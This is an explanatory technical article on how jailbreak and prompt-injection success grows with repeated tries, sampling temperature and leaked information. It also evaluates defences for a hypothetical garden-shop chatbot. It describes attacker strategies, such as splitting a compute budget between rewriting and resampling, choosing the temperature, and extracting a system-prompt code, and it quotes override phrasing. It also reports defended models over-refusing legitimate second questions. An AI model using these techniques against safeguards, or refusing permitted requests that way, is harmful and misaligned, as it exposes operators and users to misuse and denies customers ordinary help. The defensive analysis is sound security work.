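Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured this growth on models that are now outdated. They sent 159 harmful requests up to 10,000 times each, making small random changes to the text every time, and checked by hand the replies that their judge had flagged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6 percent of the requests when asked once without changes, to 41 percent within 100 varied tries and to 78 percent within 10,000. If S is the success rate after K tries, the results roughly followed a power law,

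−ln S = a × K^(−b),

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. When S is close to 1, the left side is nearly equal to the failure rate. With b at 0.3, for example, ten times as many tries cut it in half. A curve fitted to the first 1,000 tries predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text, although the forecasts were too low for the models that ended with high rates.

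The power law is puzzling because the failure rate for any one prompt should fall exponentially, as (1 − p)^K, where p is the chance of success on each try and K is the number of tries. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this for each prompt in Hughes and colleagues' data. It also showed that the average can still follow a power law if enough prompts have a tiny chance of success. Near p = 0, the density of prompts has to be proportional to p^(b−1), which gives an average failure rate proportional to K^(−b) when K is large. The evenly spread goals above are the case where b = 1. Llama 3 8B did not have enough of these very hard prompts. Every prompt succeeded against it before the tries ran out, and the success rate rose faster than a power law.

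Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this idea into a forecasting method. They assume that the chances of success follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If S(n) is the success rate after n tries, the forecast for a larger number K is

S(K) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n / K)^b.

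For example, if 60 percent of goals fall within 100 tries and b is 0.4, about 84 percent should fall within 1,000. The method used 100 tries per prompt to predict the result at 1,000, with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler baseline. Feng and colleagues also found that the more successful attack on one try isn't always more successful over many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower one-shot success rate than another but had overtaken it by the fifteenth try.

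Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that text added to the request can change the form of the curve. They call this prompt injection, but its aim is to get past refusals, so by objective it is a jailbreak. Their formula for the failure rate is

1 − S(K) ≈ C × K^(−ν) × e^(−μK),

where C, ν and μ are fitted constants. Without added text, μ is about zero and only the slow power law remains. With it, μ can be positive, and the exponential factor soon dominates. The difference depends on the hardest prompts. If some are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero. If even the safest prompt keeps a chance of failure above some minimum, μ is positive. In their tests, the added text produced the faster growth on Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, while a stronger model that they call GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed close to the power law under attack.

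In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes both the fixed exponent and the exponential stage. In Biroli's model, the logarithm of a prompt's chance of success roughly follows a bell curve. This leaves fewer extremely hard prompts than a power law needs, so the exponent should rise slowly with the number of tries. Biroli tested this on 400 harmful prompts, with 10,000 randomly changed versions of each. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the measured exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 tries to 0.89 at 3,000. No single prompt accounted for more than half of the remaining failures over that range, so one unusually hard prompt can't explain the rise.

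The proposed explanation for the exponential stage is that any finite set of prompts has a hardest one. In the garden shop example, once the attacker has the poem, the average failure rate is half of 0.999^K. That curve is exponential only because the set contains nothing harder than FERN20. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Biroli's data departed from the predicted curve after roughly 100 tries, when attacks on even the hardest prompt had usually succeeded. When Biroli tested random subsets of the prompts, the larger ones reached the exponential stage later, as this explanation predicts.

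Halder and colleagues could still be right about added text. They used text from two optimisation methods, GCG and AutoDAN, and Biroli excludes such methods from the barrier model. But a stronger attack makes the hardest prompt easier, so a finite set would reach its exponential stage sooner even if the underlying law stayed the same. Testing the same added text on increasingly large sets of prompts would help distinguish the two explanations. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* describes the pattern differently, with success rising quickly as the attacker's computing power increases and then levelling off.

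The dispute matters to testers mostly when they project far beyond their data. Biroli fitted the curves to at most 100 tries and compared their forecasts with results up to 10,000 tries. The barrier model's estimate of the share of prompts still unbroken was typically off by a factor of about 1.2. The Beta method was off by a factor of 1.7 for the smaller Qwen model and 1.9 for the larger one. Up to about 300 tries, the two methods did equally well on the smaller model.

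### Biroli's temperature formula

Biroli's model also predicts what temperature does. It borrows from physics, where heat helps particles over an energy barrier. For one version of a prompt, the chance that a single reply is harmful is

p = min(1, e^(−α − η/T)).

- **T** is the temperature.
- **α** is a barrier that belongs to the prompt. It stays the same at every temperature and for every version of the text.
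- **η** is a second barrier, which belongs to the particular version. The formula divides it by T, so a higher temperature makes it easier to cross.
- **min** keeps the probability from exceeding 1.

Across the versions of one prompt, η varies at random around an average of 1/β, with low values more common than high ones. Averaging over the versions gives the chance of success for a randomly changed prompt,

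q = e^(−α) × βT / (1 + βT).

The table uses invented barriers to show the effect on one reply.

| Version | α | η | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 22% | 37% | 43% |
| Hard because of η | 0.5 | 6 | 0.0004% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| Hard because of α | 6 | 0.5 | 0.09% | 0.15% | 0.18% |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increases the chance of a harmful reply by the most percentage points for the easy version, but an attacker who can retry would soon succeed with that version anyway. At T = 1, 100 replies to either hard version have a 14 percent chance of including a harmful one. At T = 1.5, that chance is 67 percent for the version with the high η and only 16 percent for the one with the high α. A one-shot test at a single temperature can't distinguish the two.

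Biroli fitted the model to five open models. The total barrier in the table is −ln q, so a higher value means a lower chance of success.

| Model | Prompts | Versions × replies per prompt | Average α | Average total barrier at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 400 | 100 × 300 | 1.81 | 3.07 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 400 | 100 × 300 | 2.14 | 4.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 100 | 40 × 32 | 0.47 | 2.75 |
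| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 40 × 32 | 2.68 | 3.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base version | 100 | 40 × 20 | 0.56 | 0.72 |

Biroli adjusted the strength of the random changes to suit each model, so the totals can't be used to rank the models by safety. Gemma's barrier consists almost entirely of α, while most of Llama's depends on temperature. Based on the fitted averages, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 would multiply the success rate on a typical prompt by about 2.7 for Llama and 1.4 for Gemma. Biroli varied the temperature only for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, so this comparison is untested.

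That test used 100 prompts, with 100 versions of each and 300 replies per version. Biroli fitted α at T = 1 and then predicted the results at 0.5, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.5 from

p(T) = e^(−α(1 − 1/T)) × p(1)^(1/T).

The errors were 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than those of a simpler law, p(1)^(1/T), which treats the whole barrier as sensitive to temperature. For the version in the first table that is hard because of α, the simpler law predicts a success rate of 1.3 percent at T = 1.5 instead of 0.18 percent. The fitted α also stayed about the same at all five temperatures, as the model requires.

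The formula predicts that raising the temperature never reduces success, even though success should fall when the harmful opening is already the most likely one. It also doesn't account for replies that stop making sense at high temperatures. As T approaches 0, it predicts that almost every attack fails, which doesn't match what Hughes and colleagues found with greedy decoding.

Another weakness is that Biroli's temperature results rely on labels from Granite Guardian, a model that marks harmful text. In a blind check of 500 replies from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Biroli estimated that only 14 percent of the replies Granite flagged were harmful. For a stricter judge, the figure was 79 percent, and the forecasts for large numbers of tries also held up with that judge's labels.

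Such errors matter more when an attack is repeated, because one false alarm is enough to count a prompt as broken. On the 20 hardest prompts, Granite wrongly flagged about 1.4 percent of replies. At that rate, a prompt that never produced a harmful reply would have a 76 percent chance of being counted as broken within 100 tries.

### When the attacker supplies the randomness

Hughes and colleagues repeated unchanged requests 500 times at temperature 0 and gained very little. A developer might conclude that this setting stops attackers from benefiting from retries.

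Lowering the temperature to 0 doesn't stop a repeated attack if the attacker changes the message each time. With random changes to the text, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the final success rate by between 0.7 percentage points, for Claude 3 Opus, and 27.7 points, for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each new wording slightly changes the model's probabilities, so some wordings make a harmful reply the most likely one even without random sampling.

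Hughes and colleagues also sent successful messages again, 100 times each. Those that had worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked again 46.0 percent of the time at temperature 1 and 51.7 percent at temperature 0. At temperature 0, individual messages tended to work either nearly always or hardly ever. A low temperature can therefore make a successful message more reliable for anyone who copies it.

### Rewriting or trying again

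An attacker with limited computing power can use it to improve a prompt or to sample more replies to existing prompts. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* compared ways to divide a fixed compute budget between the two. Attacks usually used nearly all of it to rewrite the prompt, then tested one greedily decoded reply. Moving part of the budget to extra replies raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points. In other cases, it matched the old success rate with up to 100 times less computation.

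Extra replies helped because they took few resources to generate and because most rewriting methods barely improved the prompts. Where rewriting did work, it mainly made the model refuse less often. When the model did answer, its answers were no more likely to be seriously harmful than before.

The number of replies also changed which model looked safer. Under one attack, Gemma 3 1B seemed more resistant than Llama 3.1 8B when the researchers judged one reply per request, but less resistant when they judged 50. Gemma was more prone to rare, severely harmful replies, which a single reply seldom reveals. The study covered four open models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the gains may differ in size for the largest models.

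### How much each reply gives away

So far, the attacker has learned nothing from a failed try. In practice a refusal can contain hints, and some services also show token probabilities or the model's chain of thought. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, measure this help in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If I is the number of bits that each reply reveals about what the attacker wants to know, and ε is the chance of failure the attacker will accept, the number of queries is at least

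log₂(1/ε) / I.

When ε is 1 percent, log₂(1/ε) is about 6.6, so the attacker needs at least 66 queries if each reply reveals 0.1 bits and 664 if each reveals 0.01. Reducing the leakage per reply tenfold therefore requires ten times as many queries, while reducing ε from 1 percent to 0.01 percent only doubles the number.

If a secret has many possible values, the attacker also has to narrow them down. A random code of six letters and digits contains about 31 bits, so an attacker who could get only yes-or-no answers from the bot would need about 31 questions. FERN20 is easier to find, because a garden shop's code is likely to be a plant name followed by a round number. If the bot prints the code, the attacker gets all of it in one reply.

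Kaneko and Baldwin tested the relationship on seven models, with up to 2,000 queries per attack. They plotted the number of queries against the leakage, both on logarithmic scales, where exact inverse proportion gives a slope of −1. The slopes were between −0.97 and −1.03 for attacks that adapted to the replies, and between −0.32 and 0.26 for attacks that reworded a request without using the replies. Adaptive attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answer, about a hundred when they also saw token probabilities, and a few dozen when they saw the model's reasoning. Attackers who only reworded their requests needed far more queries and gained little from the extra information.

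The researchers then lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 and, in a separate sweep, top-p from 0.95 to 0.5. They tested system-prompt leakage, where success meant recovering a text very close to the original, and jailbreaks. In both tasks, lower settings reduced the leakage and meant the attacker needed more queries, while the slope stayed near −1. This is some of the most direct evidence that sampling settings affect system-prompt extraction.

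Each point in these sweeps averages several models, so a model that behaved differently would not stand out. Kaneko and Baldwin also describe the points as moving upward in parallel as the settings fall, so an attack needs more queries even at the same measured leakage. The bound contains only I and ε, so it can't explain that part of the effect. The bound also fits a hidden system prompt better than a jailbreak, because the prompt is a fixed text that the attacker can learn piece by piece, while a jailbreak's success can change from one reply to the next.

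### Where the calculations stop applying

All these curves assume that the attacker can keep trying. Suppose that each failed request for FERN20 has a 5 percent chance of getting the customer's account suspended. If p is the chance of success per try and d the chance that a failure leads to suspension, the chance of getting the code first is

p / (p + (1 − p) × d).

With p at 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one success in a limited number of tries is only 2 percent, although unlimited tries would almost certainly succeed. If a higher temperature raised p to 1 percent, that chance would rise to 17 percent. Temperature therefore still matters when tries are limited, but rare successes matter much less than they appear to in the curves for 10,000 tries.

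Some detectors stop an attack before it succeeds by looking at several messages together. The detector in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* judges messages one at a time while a session is short. Once the pattern of messages looks like an attempt to extract the system prompt, it blocks the rest of the session. An attacker can spread the attempts over many accounts, so such monitoring has to cover all users' traffic, as *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) points out.

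The chance that a try succeeds can also change. If the garden shop's developer notices an attack and rewrites the system prompt, earlier results no longer predict later ones. Tries within one conversation aren't independent either, because earlier refusals stay in the context. An attacker who adapts may do better with each try. Resending a familiar attack may work less well after the company updates its model.

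Success rates averaged over many goals are a poor measure of the risk from tool actions that do lasting harm. Suppose the shop's bot has an unguarded function that can delete any customer's account, and each attempt to misuse it has a 0.1 percent chance of working. After 1,000 independent attempts, there is a 63 percent chance that the shop has lost at least one account. If deleting an account were one of 100 goals in a test, achieving it would add only one percentage point to the success rate.

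## Protecting a chat interface with filters, query limits and fixed settings

An application can check a message before the model reads it and the reply before the customer sees it. In between, it controls the layout of the prompt and how the software picks tokens. It can also limit how many messages each customer sends and keep a log. None of this requires changing the model, so the garden shop can do it with a model it rents.

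Ahmed and colleagues tested three of these protections, separately and together, on a support chatbot that retrieves passages from 500 product and help documents. They ran it on GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, all from 2023 or 2024. The user typed 184 of the 284 test attacks: 74 tried to override the instructions, 62 gave the bot a new role and 48 tried to extract the system prompt. The other 100 were each hidden in a document. Without protection, 71.4 percent of the attacks succeeded.

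### Filtering the message

The input filter in this test first undoes common disguises such as Base64 encoding and compares the message with a list of known attack phrases. A small model trained on attacks and harmless questions then scores the message. Depending on the result, the application blocks the message, removes the suspicious part, or passes it on with a warning for later checks.

In the garden shop, such a filter would catch a customer who tells the bot to ignore all previous instructions. On its own, it reduced the attack success rate from 71.4 to 44.2 percent. It does not check retrieved documents, and unfamiliar wording can get past it. Of the 32 attacks that got past all three protections, 12 did so with unfamiliar wording.

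The filter also blocked or altered 5.1 percent of harmless questions. Because most of a shop's messages are harmless, even this low rate can produce more false alarms than caught attacks. Suppose 50 out of 10,000 messages are attacks. At the setting Ahmed and colleagues chose, the filter detected 72.2 percent of attacks, so it would catch about 36 of the 50. It would also flag about 507 harmless messages, so about 93 percent of the flagged messages would come from ordinary customers.

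### Building the prompt

The application then puts the prompt together. In the test, it labelled the developer's text, the retrieved passages and the user's message with different tags, and told the model to refuse any instruction that conflicted with a higher-ranked source. It also scanned the retrieved passages for commands. Together, these measures reduced the attack success rate to 51.8 percent. The input filter reduced it further, but these measures affected only 1.3 percent of harmless questions.

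The tags are ordinary text, and the model may not follow them. The shop should also remove these tags from customers' messages so that customers can't imitate the developer's. The usual instruction hierarchy ranks the user above retrieved passages. Ahmed and colleagues reverse that order, though they allow the passages to supply only facts. The usual order seems safer for a shop whose suppliers write the product pages.

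The scanner looked only for explicit commands, and eight of the 32 remaining attacks used a document that made a suggestion instead. One example is a help page that ends with a bracketed remark proposing a different style of reply.

### Fixing the sampling settings

Customers of a deployed product shouldn't be able to set temperature, top-k or top-p, because an attacker would choose whatever settings suit the attack. They would use a high temperature for a message that rarely works, and temperature 0 for one that already makes "Sure" the most likely start of the reply.

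Letting users choose the settings also makes the developer's tests less useful, since a bot that resists an attack under the default settings may not resist it under others. The server therefore has to set the values itself. Removing the temperature slider from the web page isn't enough if the server still accepts a value sent with a message. Customers of a support bot lose little from fixed settings, though people who write fiction with a chat model might miss the controls.

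Lowering temperature or top-p is a weak defence by itself. Greedy decoding stops attacks that depend on an improbable token, but an attack still works if it makes the harmful opening the most probable one. Ahmed and colleagues ran all three models at temperature 0, and 71.4 percent of attacks succeeded. They didn't try higher temperatures, so the result doesn't show whether the low setting helped. A low top-p can make an attack more likely to succeed. If "Sure" has a probability of 0.55 and "Sorry" has 0.45, setting top-p to 0.5 discards the refusal.

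Developers can no longer choose these settings in many of the newest commercial models either. The table combines Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, its migration guide for Opus 5, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* and Google's guide.

| Models | What developers can set |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic tells developers to leave out all three settings, and some values cause an error |
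| Claude Opus 5 | Any value other than the default causes an error |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | No temperature or top-p |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Temperature and top-p, but only with reasoning switched off |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite | The service ignores all three settings |

Google announced its change on July 21, 2026. The change also covers later Gemini models, so the settings should have no effect on Gemini 4 Argon, which came out in October. A shop that runs an open model on its own server still has all three controls and has to set them to fixed values itself.

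Two related changes block other attacks. While a GPT-6 model is reasoning, OpenAI doesn't provide the token probabilities that helped adaptive attackers in Kaneko and Baldwin's tests. Anthropic and Google reject requests in which the application writes the beginning of the model's reply, which is how Qi and colleagues got harmful answers from Llama 2.

### Filtering the reply

The simplest output filter searches each reply for FERN20. The broader filter in the test compared each reply with the system prompt, looked for phrases that acknowledge new instructions, and used Llama Guard 2 to score the reply for harmful content. It also measured how far the reply strayed from the bot's normal style.

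This was the most effective single protection, with a success rate of 38.6 percent, but it also blocked the largest share of harmless questions, 6.7 percent. If a filter needs the finished reply, customers can't watch the text appear as the model writes it. The filter may also act too late, since blocking a message that reports a cancelled order doesn't restore the order.

The scoring probably makes the filter look more effective than it was. Ahmed and colleagues counted a system prompt as leaked when the reply's similarity to it was at least 0.85, which was also the filter's threshold for blocking a reply. They used Llama Guard 2 both to block harmful replies and to count them. For these two goals, the scoring would therefore miss many of the same attacks as the filter. A reply that says only "The code is FERN20" may not be similar enough to the whole system prompt to be blocked or counted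 as a leak.

### Three protections together

| Protections | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless questions blocked or altered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0% |
| Input filter | 44.2% | 5.1% |
| Prompt construction | 51.8% | 1.3% |
| Output filter | 38.6% | 6.7% |
| Input filter and prompt construction | 31.5% | 5.8% |
| Input and output filters | 26.7% | 6.9% |
| Prompt construction and output filter | 22.4% | 7.4% |
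| All three | 11.3% | 4.8% |

For comparison, the open-source toolkit NeMo Guardrails with its default protections let through 35.1 percent of the attacks and blocked 8.4 percent of the harmless questions.

Ahmed and colleagues write that the combined effect exceeds the sum of the separate ones, but their figures don't support this. The separate reductions add up to 79.6 percentage points, and the combined reduction is 60.1. It makes more sense to multiply. If each protection let through the same share of attacks whatever the others did, the success rate would be

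71.4 × (44.2 / 71.4) × (51.8 / 71.4) × (38.6 / 71.4) ≈ 17.3 percent.

The measured 11.3 percent is lower, so the protections do seem to complement one another.

The full system's false-alarm rate of 4.8 percent is harder to believe because it is below the input filter's own 5.1 percent. The full system includes that filter, and a later check can't release a question that an earlier one has blocked. The paper says that prompt construction keeps attacks away from the output filter, but that doesn't explain the rate for harmless questions, which contain no attacks. The test used only 224 harmless questions, so the gap between 4.8 and 7.4 percent is about six questions. A developer would do better to plan for at least 7 percent.

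The three protections added a small delay, with a median of 61.2 milliseconds: 20.5 for the input filter, 11.5 for prompt construction and 29.2 for the output filter. The model itself typically takes 300 to 2,000 milliseconds. These measurements come from a machine handling one request at a time, and a busy shop might see longer delays.

With an 11.3 percent success rate per attack, an attacker who tries ten different attacks has a 70 percent chance of at least one success, if the attacks are independent. The rate may be higher for new attacks. Ahmed and colleagues enlarged the dataset by having GPT-4o paraphrase each original attack twice, so the input filter may well have trained on close variants of the attacks in the test.

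### Filters that learn the look of an attack

A filter trained on examples learns whatever separates the attacks from the harmless text in those examples. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, argue that this is often a superficial feature, such as a typical phrase or a position late in the prompt. Let φ be such a feature and z the label "attack" or "harmless". If

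I(φ; z) ≫ I(intent; z),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another, the filter can score well in training by relying on φ and disregarding what the writer wants.

The test for position used prompts that each contained two harmless exam questions. Llama 3 and Mistral received these prompts with and without StruQ and SecAlign, two defences that train the model itself to resist injection. The table shows how often each version refused questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test.

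| Defence | Llama 3, first question | Llama 3, second question | Mistral, first question | Mistral, second question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 4.0% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% | 1.1% | 89.6% |

When a prompt contained five questions, Mistral with StruQ refused more often the later a question came. A second task after the first resembles the injections that these defences teach a model to ignore, so the refusals are partly due to the model applying that training to legitimate questions. A customer who asks about compost and then about delivery in the same message might not get an answer about delivery.

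Li and colleagues also tested five ready-made filters on 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, such as "override". They then removed those words and ran the filters again.

| Filter | Ordinary harmless text flagged | Prompts with trigger words flagged | Same prompts without the words flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
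| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The paper's main figure, an increase in false refusals of up to 50 percent from a single trigger word, matches LakeraGuard's rise from 9.1 to 58.5 percent, but those two rates come from different texts. Removing the trigger words from the same prompts lowered LakeraGuard's rate by only about 11 points, so something else about the prompts must explain most of the rise. The words made a difference of 30 points for ProtectAIv2, while Deepset flagged nearly all the prompts with or without them.

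The accuracy figures behind a further claim, that defended models do worse on unfamiliar topics, appear to come from the same paired questions, so refusals to answer the second question explain much of the drop. On the first questions alone, Llama 3's accuracy on MMLU still fell from 68 percent to 60 percent with StruQ and 55 percent with SecAlign.

A filter that relies on surface features can block harmless messages and miss attacks. A garden shop customer who writes, "Please ignore my previous message, I meant the 20-litre pots," might look like an attacker. An actual attacker might claim to be new on the till and ask which staff offer to enter, without using any suspicious words. A stricter filter would block more customers like the first and might still let the second message through. Li and colleagues measured only refusals of harmless text. The evidence for missed attacks comes from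 elsewhere, such as the chatbot test, where 12 new phrasings got past every protection.

One suggestion is to train on harmless examples that look like attacks, but it is unclear how this would affect the detection of real attacks. Ahmed and colleagues propose retraining the input filter every month on confirmed attacks and confirmed false alarms. Somebody has to review those cases by hand, and a newly phrased attack may get past the filter until the next retraining.

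### Query limits and logs

If each independent try for FERN20 has a 0.1 percent chance of success, an attacker has about a 1 percent chance of getting the code in 10 tries, 10 percent in 100 and 63 percent in 1,000. A limit of ten messages a day therefore keeps the chance for one account to about 1 percent on the first day. But the same account reaches 1,000 tries after 100 days, and someone with 100 accounts can make that many in a single day. The shop can make extra accounts more expensive by requiring a past purchase, but this would shut out people with a question before their first order.

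The shop could also suspend accounts after three flagged messages. If the filter flags and blocks 72.2 percent of attacks, an attacker would lose each account after about four messages, and only about one of those would reach the model. Getting 1,000 attempts to the model would take nearly 900 accounts. But an attacker who finds a wording that the filter doesn't recognise would lose no accounts.

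This rule would also harm ordinary customers. If the filter flags 5.1 percent of harmless messages, each independently of the others, about 8 percent of customers who send 20 messages would lose their accounts, compared with about 0.1 percent of those who send five. In practice the flags would cluster, and someone asking how to override a greenhouse thermostat could trigger the filter three times in one conversation.

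Operators can use logs to detect attacks spread over many accounts. Ahmed and colleagues propose an alert when the share of conversations that trigger a filter rises significantly above normal (p < 0.01), though they didn't test it. If the shop has 2,000 conversations a day and 2 percent of them (40) normally trigger a filter, the alert would go off at about 55. An attacker using 100 accounts on one day would probably set it off, but the same accounts spread over a month would add only three or four cases a day.

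In an older version of its advice, OWASP describes periodic checks of a model's input and output as useful for finding weaknesses but "not a mitigation". Logs that keep full conversations also store customers' addresses and complaints, which the shop then has to protect.

### The garden shop with every protection in place

| Protection | What it stops | Flaw it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Familiar orders to ignore the instructions | New wording, and anything in a supplier's page |
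| Prompt construction | Many commands hidden in a supplier's page | Suggestions that don't look like commands |
| Fixed settings | Customers choosing the temperature that suits their attack | Messages that work under greedy decoding |
| Output filter | Replies that print FERN20 or repeat the system prompt | A disguised code, and actions the bot has already taken |
| Query limit | Thousands of tries from one account | Attacks that work at once, or from many accounts |
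| Log | Further use of an attack that staff have noticed | Damage done before anyone looks |

Customer 1207's question about order 48213 could still get past every protection in the table, because neither the message nor the reply looks suspicious. The attack needs only one try, and the log shows a normal conversation. Only the ownership check in the order function would stop it.

That check doesn't work on a scene about a gardener and a dying tree, because no database records whether the gardener's speech contains usable instructions. For such scenes, the shop has to rely on the model's refusals and an output filter, which will sometimes block a harmless answer about removing a stump.
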